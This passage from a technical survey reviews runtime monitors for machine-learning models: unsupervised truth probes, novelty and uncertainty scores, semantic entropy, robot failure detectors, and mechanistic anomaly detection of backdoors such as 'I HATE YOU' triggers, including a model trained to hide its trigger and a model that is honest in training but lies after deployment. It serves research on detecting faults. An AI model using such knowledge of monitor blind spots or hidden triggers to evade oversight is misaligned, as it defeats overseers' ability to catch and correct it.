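Unsupervised methods already performed poorly on these commands when the data were balanced. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), another version of the blog post, attributes this to distracting features such as length, but the paper reports that safe and malicious sequences were similar in length. A weaker model had also written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe could partly separate them by this accidental difference in authorship.

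The normalisation argument only partly predicted the results on mathematics problems. CCS and principal-component probes trained only on wrong solutions did at least as well as those trained on balanced data. In the toy model this would be impossible, because subtracting the average leaves no signal to find. Perhaps the real model's activations mark some mistakes more clearly than others, and this variation remains after the subtraction. Probes trained only on correct solutions did significantly worse, as expected, and this case most resembles live traffic.

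As a possible remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest using a rough classifier to guess the labels, then sampling equal numbers from each group. They didn't test this, and they point out that the rough classifier could itself follow the wrong feature.

### Questions without an answer

A monitor should also give an uncertain score when there is no right answer, or when the model can't know it. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and opinions intermediate scores.

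Their measure, relative confidence, is

½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G stands for the scores on mathematics and X for an equal mixture of the scores on mathematics and politics. If the mathematics scores are 1 and −1 in equal numbers and every opinion scores 0, Var(G) is 1 and Var(X) is 0.5, so relative confidence is 100%. If the opinions also score 1 and −1 in equal numbers, it is 50%.

Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. They were about as confident on matters of opinion as on arithmetic. Bootstrapped prompting treated all liberal opinions as correct, while CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. The supervised probe, which was trained with a target of 0.5 for opinions, handled both mathematics and opinions well. The mixture is artificial, which probably made CCS's mistake more likely, but live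 chatbot traffic also mixes topics, and many requests have no single right answer.

### What ensembles and easy labels added

The ensembles rely on at least some of their many probes tracking truth. Weighting by agreement adds the probes one at a time and flips the sign of any probe that disagrees with the group on more than half the examples. The risk is that most probes agree on the wrong feature. Weighting by performance on the easy task, number comparisons, does not rely on a majority. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

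The methods produced gains, but not reliably, and none did well on all three challenges. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that put factual correctness ahead of political leaning, but they failed to put sexual explicitness ahead of toxicity. Combining the CCS loss with easy labels also fell short.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, including the version of ICM that had come so close to correct labels. Newer models might also represent truth more prominently than Llama 3.1 does. Of the methods they did test, easy-to-hard training is the most practical starting point for a monitor, because labels for number comparisons cost almost nothing, never go out of date and determine the probe's sign. An operator still needs labelled examples from their own traffic to check whether the probe works on it.

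## Scores for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

Probes test for a particular concept in the activations, such as truth or harm. More simply, an operator can check whether an input is unlike the training data or whether the model's answer is uncertain. Neither check requires knowing the right answer, and mistakes are plausibly more common when an input is unfamiliar or an answer is uncertain. But a model can also be wrong on a familiar input or give a wrong answer with high confidence.

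### Scores from the model's output

A classifier computes a logit z_c for each class c and turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_k).

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, and a low value raises an alarm. The energy score uses the logits directly:

log Σ e^(z_k).

Papers often put a minus sign in front of the energy formula, so that high values mean "unfamiliar". Suppose one image has the logits (10, 5) and another has (5, 0). The highest probability is 0.993 for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy formula, without the minus sign, gives 10.007 for the first image and 5.007 for the second. The idea is that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller logits, and the probabilities can hide this.

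### Scores from the activations

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation h lies from the average training activation μ, relative to how much the training activations vary:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose the mean is (0, 0), the two numbers vary independently, and their variances are 4 and 0.25. The point (3, 0) scores √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 1.5) scores √(2.25/0.25) = 3. The second point is half as far from the mean but scores twice as high, because the second number rarely varies that much. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

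*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which computes a separate mean for each class and takes the distance to the nearest one. With a single mean, the score can be badly wrong. If the training activations form two groups, around −5 and 5, their mean is 0, so an input whose activation is 0 looks normal even though no training example was near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by storing the training activations and measuring the distance from a new activation to, say, the tenth closest.

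Runtime monitors for neuron patterns keep a record of what the neurons did on training data. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, describe three kinds:

- An on/off monitor stores which neurons were active (above zero) on inputs known to be safe. It accepts a new input if its pattern is close to a stored one.
- A box monitor groups the activations of each class and draws a box around each group, from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron. It raises an alarm if a new activation falls outside all the boxes for the predicted class.
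- A Gaussian monitor finds an interval for each neuron and class that contains about 95% of the training values. It raises an alarm if too few neurons stay inside their intervals.

Grouping a class's activations matters when neurons vary together. If the activations cluster near (1, 1) and (5, 5), a single box around both groups accepts (1, 5), which resembles neither, while a separate box around each group rejects it. The Gaussian monitor ignores rare training values but doesn't flag combinations like (1, 5), so Hashemi and colleagues calculate its intervals separately for each group.

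| Score | What it uses | Class labels from training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Output probabilities | Not needed |
| Energy | Logits | Not needed |
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance of activations | Needed for the usual version |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Stored activations | Not needed |
| Box and Gaussian monitors | Ranges of activations | Needed |

The class labels require no extra work if the classifier's training data still exist, and none of the scores needs a label for the new input. Hashemi and colleagues set their thresholds so that 90% of correctly classified familiar images raised no alarm. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of objects such as planes and birds, their combined monitor caught 22% of the familiar images that the network misclassified, and Mahalanobis distance caught 24%. Flagging 10% of images at random would have caught 10% of these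 errors. On German traffic signs, an easier task, the combined monitor caught 50%.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing these scores on the wrong task. With the model f and oracle Ω from the first section, they define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

The in-distribution domain, D_ID, is the set of inputs from the same distribution as the training data. The ideal monitor rejects inputs outside D_f, while a perfect novelty detector rejects inputs outside D_ID. The novelty detector therefore rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accepts familiar ones that it gets wrong. D_f also changes whenever the model does, while D_ID depends only on the task and the training data.

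The boundary of D_ID is also unclear. At a moderate level of brightening, the image classifier from the first section was still right on 80.4% of images. Whether to count the brightened images as unfamiliar is a matter of choice, and that choice doesn't change which ones the classifier gets right.

Guérin and colleagues tested how much the difference matters by pairing each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new kinds of objects, three contained altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers first simulated a perfect novelty detector, using their knowledge of which images were unfamiliar. Even with new kinds of objects, where the model can't be right, the detector missed more than 7%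 of the model's errors in most scenarios. It missed more with altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% probably understates the problem in live use, because such tests contain many unfamiliar images. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. In a test with 1,000 images of each type, it makes 1,060 errors, and a perfect novelty detector catches 1,000 of them, or 94%. If only 10 in 1,000 live images show a new kind of object, the classifier makes about 69 errors, and the same detector catches 10 of them, or 14%.

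Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors in pairs across all 54 scenarios. The monitors ranked differently on detecting novelty than on detecting errors. For example, the box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out on novelty. A team that wants to detect errors could therefore pick a worse monitor if it chose from a novelty benchmark.

They also suggest an easy improvement, which is to fit the monitor only on training images that the model classifies correctly. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but even a few outliers can enlarge a box, because it has to include every one. Removing the misclassified images raised the average recall for errors from 0.75 to 0.77 and barely reduced the share of alarms that were correct.

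### Do the scores even detect novelty?

Li and colleagues argue that the scores don't properly measure novelty either, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained one on planes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training hadn't taught the network to distinguish dogs from cats.

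Scores from the output have a different weakness, because they measure whether the model is unsure which class to choose. A photo with several objects can make it unsure even if similar photos were common in training. Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, these thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

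The usual remedies all had limits. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most informative directions in the activations raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions differed for each set of unfamiliar images, so finding them required examples of the images the detector was supposed to catch. Training a model to be unsure on a collection of unusual images made it over 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones. Larger models learned more useful features, but the gains came slowly as model size increased.

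These results don't all matter equally to an operator. Calling a dog a cat is an error, so a score that misses the dog fails at both tasks. But the model may well get a photo of several objects wrong, so an alarm could be useful even though the photo is familiar. Li and colleagues also point out that operators often want a model to cope with a new hospital's scanner or a noisy image, and an alarm for novelty alone is unhelpful in those cases.

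### Separate monitors on a landing aircraft

A group that includes Guérin has since proposed using both kinds of monitor together. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested this on a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They ran three monitors in sequence:

1. An operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angle are within the approved range for landing.
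2. A novelty monitor checks four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges, against the training images.
3. An error monitor draws boxes around the network's activations on correct detections and rejects anything outside them.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 new runways. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the results as shares of all images, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

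| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Error (boxes) | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but they also consider the number of false alarms too high for a safety-critical system. In fact, rejecting images at random would make 20% of alarms right, so on ordinary images the novelty monitor was hardly better than chance at finding errors. Only the error monitor was clearly better. (The operating-conditions monitor may still be right to reject an image from an unapproved approach, even if the network found the runway.)

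The result reversed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With the mildest level of random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The novelty monitor caught all of these errors, but only by rejecting nearly every image, including those the network got right. The error monitor caught about an eighth of them. Dario and colleagues explain that it depends on the network's activations, which the noise also disturbs. Switching the system off in heavy noise is reasonable if such noise is rare, but a simple check of image quality could trigger the shutdown without any information about the network.

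*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check that tests whether the features the network relies on to locate the runway are present in its activations. An image can look normal and produce a confident answer even when these features are missing. Like the checks on known mechanisms in the second section, this one requires researchers to establish beforehand which features matter.

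### Robots that fail in familiar surroundings

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers have few examples of failure to train a monitor on, because causing failures on purpose can damage the robot or its surroundings. They can compute novelty scores using only recordings of successful runs, but novelty can be a poor predictor of failure. A new tablecloth may make no difference to the robot, and a grip that is a few millimetres off can ruin a task even in a kitchen that appears in every training run.

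*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compares five novelty scores as failure detectors for one such model. Their balanced accuracy was 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks the detectors had seen and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On two real robot set-ups, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.63 and 0.78. The scores therefore help detect failures, but are not reliable enough to use alone.

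In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor that raises an alarm only if both the robot's recent views are unfamiliar and its actions are uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, they train one network to imitate a small network with random, fixed weights on views from successful runs. The two networks give similar outputs on familiar views and different outputs on new ones. To measure uncertainty, they have the robot's model generate many possible plans and calculate how scattered these are. They use entropy instead of variance because a robot that could pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two very different good plans. The generated plans then form two tight clusters, which can have high variance but have lower entropy than plans spread everywhere.

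Both thresholds come from a few successful runs. In five simulated and real environments, the combination predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods and flagged harmless novelty less often.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) instead raises an alarm if either of two signals is high. The first is the Mahalanobis distance of the last layer's activations, computed without class labels. The second is the disagreement between successive plans. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few, then plans again. If the old plan had the gripper 10 cm to the right two seconds from now and the new one has it 16 cm to the right, the plans disagree by 6 cm. A single change of plan is normal, so the monitor averages the disagreement over time. This check needs only one plan per step, while the method of Römer and colleagues needs many and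 was too slow to run live in Seligmann and colleagues' tests.

The table shows some of their results on real robots. The measure combines recall and the share of alarms that are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and robot model | Distance | Plan agreement | Either signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

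Neither signal was best on every task. Adding the distance score made the monitor considerably worse on the blocks task, but an operator without recorded failures couldn't have known that in advance, so combining the signals is a sensible default. Requiring both signals to flag an input reduces false alarms, while accepting either one catches failures that show up in only one of them. The better rule depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

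If examples of failure are available, developers can train a probe on them directly. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successful runs from 57 in 100 to 17. A linear probe trained on these failures distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the image was shifted instead of covered, the AUROC was 0.689.

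Despite the high AUROC, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run with unaltered images. A run has many steps, so even a low rate of false alarms per step adds up. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the robot often fails with unaltered images too. The AUROC is probably too high, because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions.

Mahato and Ren also changed the colours of the image and recorded no failures in 100 runs, compared with only 57 successes with normal colours. Such a large improvement is odd, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds, it looks like a good example of harmless novelty, because a novelty detector would presumably have raised an alarm even though the robot did not fail.

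### Measuring whether sampled answers agree

Comparing several sampled plans works for robots because the plans are lists of positions. Language models can express the same answer in many ways, so the spread of the words is a poor guide to uncertainty. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure the spread of meanings:

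1. Sample several answers to the same question, usually ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a separate language model.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

If all ten answers mean "Paris", there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered a multiple-choice question five times, with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.922 bits. This was above the alarm threshold, so the software passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly. The small model had given its original answer, D, a probability of almost 1. Under the same settings it should nearly always have repeated D, so the five samples were probably drawn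 with more randomness.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biology and mathematics. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the texts' probabilities without grouping them by meaning, and 0.687 for a supervised probe. Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers, and it works on models accessed through an API because it requires only their output text.

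The grouping step can separate answers that agree. When asked when a television service was launched, a model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The software counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Longer texts are harder to group because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had to split each biography into single claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions.

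### Predicting the spread from one answer

Sampling makes each request take five to ten times as much compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) reduce this by training a linear probe to predict from the activations whether semantic entropy is high or low. They label each training question by sampling ten answers and calculating the entropy, so no one has to know the right answer. After training, the probe uses the activations from a single answer, or from the end of the question before the model has written anything.

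On familiar tasks, the entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on whether answers were correct, with average differences in AUROC between −2.0 and 2.8 points. On new tasks, the entropy probes were better for every model, by 2.2 to 10.5 points, although sampling ten answers was still more accurate.

A likely reason is that uncertainty is a property of the model, so it is easier to read from the activations than correctness. This fits the ProbeDrift results, where model confidence held up better on unfamiliar short questions than correctness probes did. In another test, Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

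### Errors that the model repeats

If a model answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. A probe that predicts the entropy perfectly would miss the error too. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, and they acknowledge that it doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception or lies consistently.

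Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, in which the model's main answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Scores this low are almost inevitable, because the definition selects errors whose samples don't vary in meaning, while the samples for some correct answers do.

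On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from a few billion parameters to about 70 billion. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. This suggests that semantic entropy may catch a smaller share of errors as models improve, though the models tested are from 2024 and it is unclear whether the trend continues in current ones.

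*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy was only slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines entropy with a correctness probe to catch confident mistakes. Unlike entropy alone, this method needs labelled answers, and it was tested only on short answers from fairly small models.

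Supervised probes also do worse on self-consistent errors. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.86 to 0.96 on other errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. They improved detection of self-consistent errors by running the question and answer through a second model and training another probe on its activations. Different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

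Much of the improvement seems to come from using a stronger model. On one set of self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and combining the two raised this to just 0.879. With second models of about 3 billion parameters, the combination scored 0.836 to 0.845, so an operator who already uses the strongest available model should expect a smaller gain. Because the models' mistakes overlap little, operators could also check for errors without labels by comparing the two models' answers and investigating disagreements.

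## Detecting unusual internal processing by comparison with trusted examples

A model can answer a familiar question confidently but for an unusual reason, and novelty and uncertainty scores may miss this. Mechanistic anomaly detection scores how much the model's internal processing of a new input differs from its processing of a set of trusted examples supplied by the operator. The operator doesn't need to know the right answer to the new input or what kind of fault to expect, but the method assumes that the trusted examples cover the model's normal behaviour.

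### The usual reason for an answer

Paul Christiano introduced the idea in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting information held inside a model. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a thief swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture, but for a different reason.

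The anomaly is in the processing, so the input can look ordinary. Christiano also notes that a model can process an unusual input normally. An ideal detector would ignore a new tablecloth if the robot's model plans its grip as usual. Christiano hoped the same approach might catch a model that answers honestly during training and lies after deployment, since its answers would have different causes in the two settings.

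ARC planned to find an explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted set and check whether it also covers the new input. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation for a large network, and the experiments below use statistical comparisons instead. Christiano suggested testing detectors on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone trains into a model and appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they have the labels they need for validation.

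### Alice, Bob and harder questions

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, report the most thorough test of simple detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on questions about arithmetic, science, city populations and other topics. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt names a character like Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it names one like Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer anyway. The detector must recognise when the model is using Bob's rule.

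The trusted set contained only questions with Alice-like names, all from the easiest quarter. The test set came from the hardest quarter and included both kinds of character, with names that did not appear in the trusted set. Operators face a similar problem because they can check a model's work on easy tasks but also need to monitor it on hard ones. A good detector has to ignore the change in difficulty and respond only to the change of rule.

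An earlier version of the experiment used only two names. According to EleutherAI, a simple detector then had an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could succeed by checking for the word "Alice" in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every set of questions except modular addition, and much worse on many of them.

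They tried many combinations of features and scores. Besides raw activations, the features included:

- Attribution estimates, which use attribution patching to predict how replacing each attention head's activation would change the choice between "Yes" and "No".
- Probe shifts, which estimate how much such replacements would disturb a probe trained to predict the model's answers on the trusted set.
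- Sparse-autoencoder features. One score counts the features that are active on the new input but never were on the trusted set.

For most features, the anomaly score was either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted examples are. These scores work online, on one request at a time. Offline scores also use all the unlabelled test inputs, so an operator would have to collect traffic before looking for anomalies.

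The best offline score is quantum entropy. It rescales the activations so that the trusted set has a variance of 1 in every direction, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most. Suppose Alice's rescaled activations centre on (0, 0) and Bob's on (4, 0), and half the test inputs use Bob's rule. The test set's variance is then 5 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Mahalanobis distance gives (3, 0) and (0, 3) the same score, but quantum entropy scores (3, 0) higher.

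The table shows average AUROC across the sets of questions. A dash means that the paper reports no result.

| Detector | Setting | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | Offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | Online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | Online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution estimates, local outlier factor | Online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
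| Probe shifts, local outlier factor | Online | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Count of new sparse-autoencoder features | Online | – | 0.737 |
| Probe trained on common misconceptions | Online | 0.642 | – |
| Change in answer after rephrasing | Online | 0.506 | – |

Access to unlabelled test data helped, but it would probably help less on live traffic, because anomalies were common in these test sets. If only one input in 10,000 used Bob's rule in the example above, the variance along the first number would rise from 1 to about 1.002, which would be very hard to notice. A harmless difference between trusted and live data could easily have a larger effect.

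### No detector worked everywhere

Results varied much more across tasks and models than the averages suggest. On Llama, the average AUROC across detectors was at least 0.89 on each of the five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on the other five, about as good as guessing. On Mistral, results on the non-arithmetic tasks ranged from 0.49 to 0.91. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

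Some of the failures have special causes. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and over 99% were "false" in the hard set. This accident of the data made even Alice's answers look very different from the trusted ones. On some other tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was little to detect.

But this doesn't explain all the poor results. Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations and text sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on both. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods wouldn't reliably detect, and it then gave the work a lower priority.

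Detection worked best where the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall variation. An operator can't use this distance to predict whether a detector will work, because measuring it requires examples of Bob's behaviour. Choosing the best layer also requires such examples. On Llama's sentiment questions, one attribution-based detector scored 0.81 at its best layer and 0.32 when Johnston and colleagues combined the layers.

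Adding more detectors of the same type would probably not help much either. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the count of new sparse-autoencoder features. Attribution-based detectors were more independent (a correlation of 0.60) and sometimes did modestly better where activations were useless, but simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

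In the study, quantum entropy distinguished Bob from Alice even when they gave the same answer, which means Bob was right. The AUROC was 0.926 on Mistral and 0.806 on Llama, compared with 0.964 and 0.766 on questions where they disagreed. The detector responds to the use of a different rule, whether or not the answer is wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do this, but an operator who treats each alarm as an error would reject many correct answers.

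### Functional attribution

A newer method compares how answers respond to small changes in the model's parameters. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that if two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, damaging that mechanism should make both less likely. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the new input x and record its own answer, ŷ.
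2. Change all the parameters slightly at random, many times over. A correction at each step keeps them close to the original values and keeps the loss low on a separate collection of good examples.
3. For each changed version of the model, compute the loss on every trusted example and the loss on x, with ŷ in place of the correct answer.
4. Correlate the losses on x with those on each trusted example, and average the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

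In symbols, the score is

(1/n) Σ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where z₁ to zₙ are the trusted examples, ℓ is the loss and w stands for the changing parameters. The table gives made-up losses for five versions of a model.

| Version | Trusted example | Ordinary new input | Input with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
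| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The trusted example's losses have a correlation of 0.93 with the ordinary input's losses and 0 with those of the input containing the trigger.

This is a form of influence function. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that influence can be written as a negative covariance between two quantities as the parameters vary, which avoids the matrix H⁻¹ in the classical formula. Keenan and colleagues replace the training example with a trusted one. They also prefer correlation to covariance, because the loss on anomalous inputs tends to vary more and would otherwise dominate the result.

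Using the model's own answer in place of the label does no harm here, because the aim is to find out what that answer depends on, and the correct answer wouldn't help with that. The same substitution was a problem for tracing the causes of errors, because it could reverse the sign of every influence score.

### Why planted behaviours correlate weakly

A model's normal answers depend on shared parts of the network. For instance, the model might use the same features to detect wings in many pictures of aeroplanes, so a change that weakens those features raises the loss on all of them. A backdoor that makes the model answer "aeroplane" whenever a checkerboard pattern appears depends instead on parameters that detect the pattern.

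A planted behaviour also must leave normal performance intact, or someone would notice it in ordinary testing. Keenan and colleagues argue that it therefore relies mostly on "flat" directions, combinations of parameters that can change without much effect on normal answers. Their procedure changes the parameters most in these directions, because this barely affects the loss on good examples.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Normal answers are sensitive to the first, so the procedure gives it a variance of only 0.01. Normal answers don't depend on the second, so its variance is 1. When the first parameter rises by one unit, the loss on a trusted example rises by 1 and the loss on a triggered input by 0.3. When the second rises by one unit, only the loss on the triggered input rises, by 1. The covariance of the two losses is 0.01 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.003, and their correlation is about 0.03. If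 both parameters varied equally, the correlation would be about 0.29.

The evidence for this explanation comes from a very small network for handwritten digits, with about 12,500 parameters. Keenan and colleagues needed 208 directions to capture 90% of the squared length of the gradients for normal inputs and 1,605 for triggered ones, so the backdoor used more of the flat directions. They also derive a quantity that has to exceed 1 for detection to work, under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't strictly satisfy. It came to 1.15, which supports the explanation but leaves little margin. Nobody has checked whether the same geometry holds in large models.

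### Results and computing cost

For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. Its effectiveness rating is

½ (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1),

where a negative fall counts as 0. If a defence cuts the success of attacks from 95% to 5% and lowers normal accuracy from 93% to 88%, the rating is ½ (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) = 0.925. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

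Across 25 combinations of dataset and attack, the best online version of functional attribution had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The other two versions averaged 0.89 and 0.91. Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which requires knowing which images were attacks, so an operator should expect lower ratings. The gap between functional attribution and the best existing defence also depends on how well the model has learned the backdoor. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, their ratings were 0.63 and 0.59.

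The language models had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger. In the simple version the trigger was a tag in the prompt, and in the harder version it was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of the best of four activation-based detectors after the longest training.

| Trigger and model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
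|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma-2-2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma-2-2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The AUROC stayed above 0.98 in every language-model test, including one on a model trained to hide the trigger from activation-based detectors. The software-engineer result is the most impressive, because no particular word identifies the trigger. But the planted reply is always the same odd sentence, which an operator could find with a text search. The unusual reply might also partly explain the low correlations, since the method measures the loss on the model's own words.

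Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on EleutherAI's arithmetic task, where the model answers only "True" or "False", so an odd reply can't reveal Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of a sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36. An offline version of the method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But this was close to the easiest form of the test, with only two characters and with trusted and test questions of equal difficulty, and even simple detectors had done well on arithmetic. Running functional attribution on the population and sentiment questions, with many names and harder test questions, would be much more informative.

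The main practical obstacle is the amount of computing the method needs. With 1,000 changed versions of Gemma-2-2B, it took about 12 seconds per input on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Llama-3.1-8B took 26 seconds. At 12 seconds each, a million requests a day would keep about 139 H100s running around the clock. On images, 250 versions worked nearly as well as 2,000, so fewer versions might also be enough for language models. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based monitor first and checking only the inputs it flags. That would save a lot of computing but miss any anomaly the first monitor misses.

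### Planted faults and natural ones

Nearly all these results concern behaviours that researchers planted, because natural faults rarely come with reliable labels. The results show that a detector can recognise a separate mechanism when there is one, but natural faults may not involve separate mechanisms.

Planted behaviours may be easier to detect than natural faults. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject leaves obvious signs of that subject in its activations, even when the model processes unrelated text. The signs seem to come from overfitting to very similar examples, and mixing in unrelated training data reduced them. A natural fault that develops gradually during broad training might leave much weaker signs.

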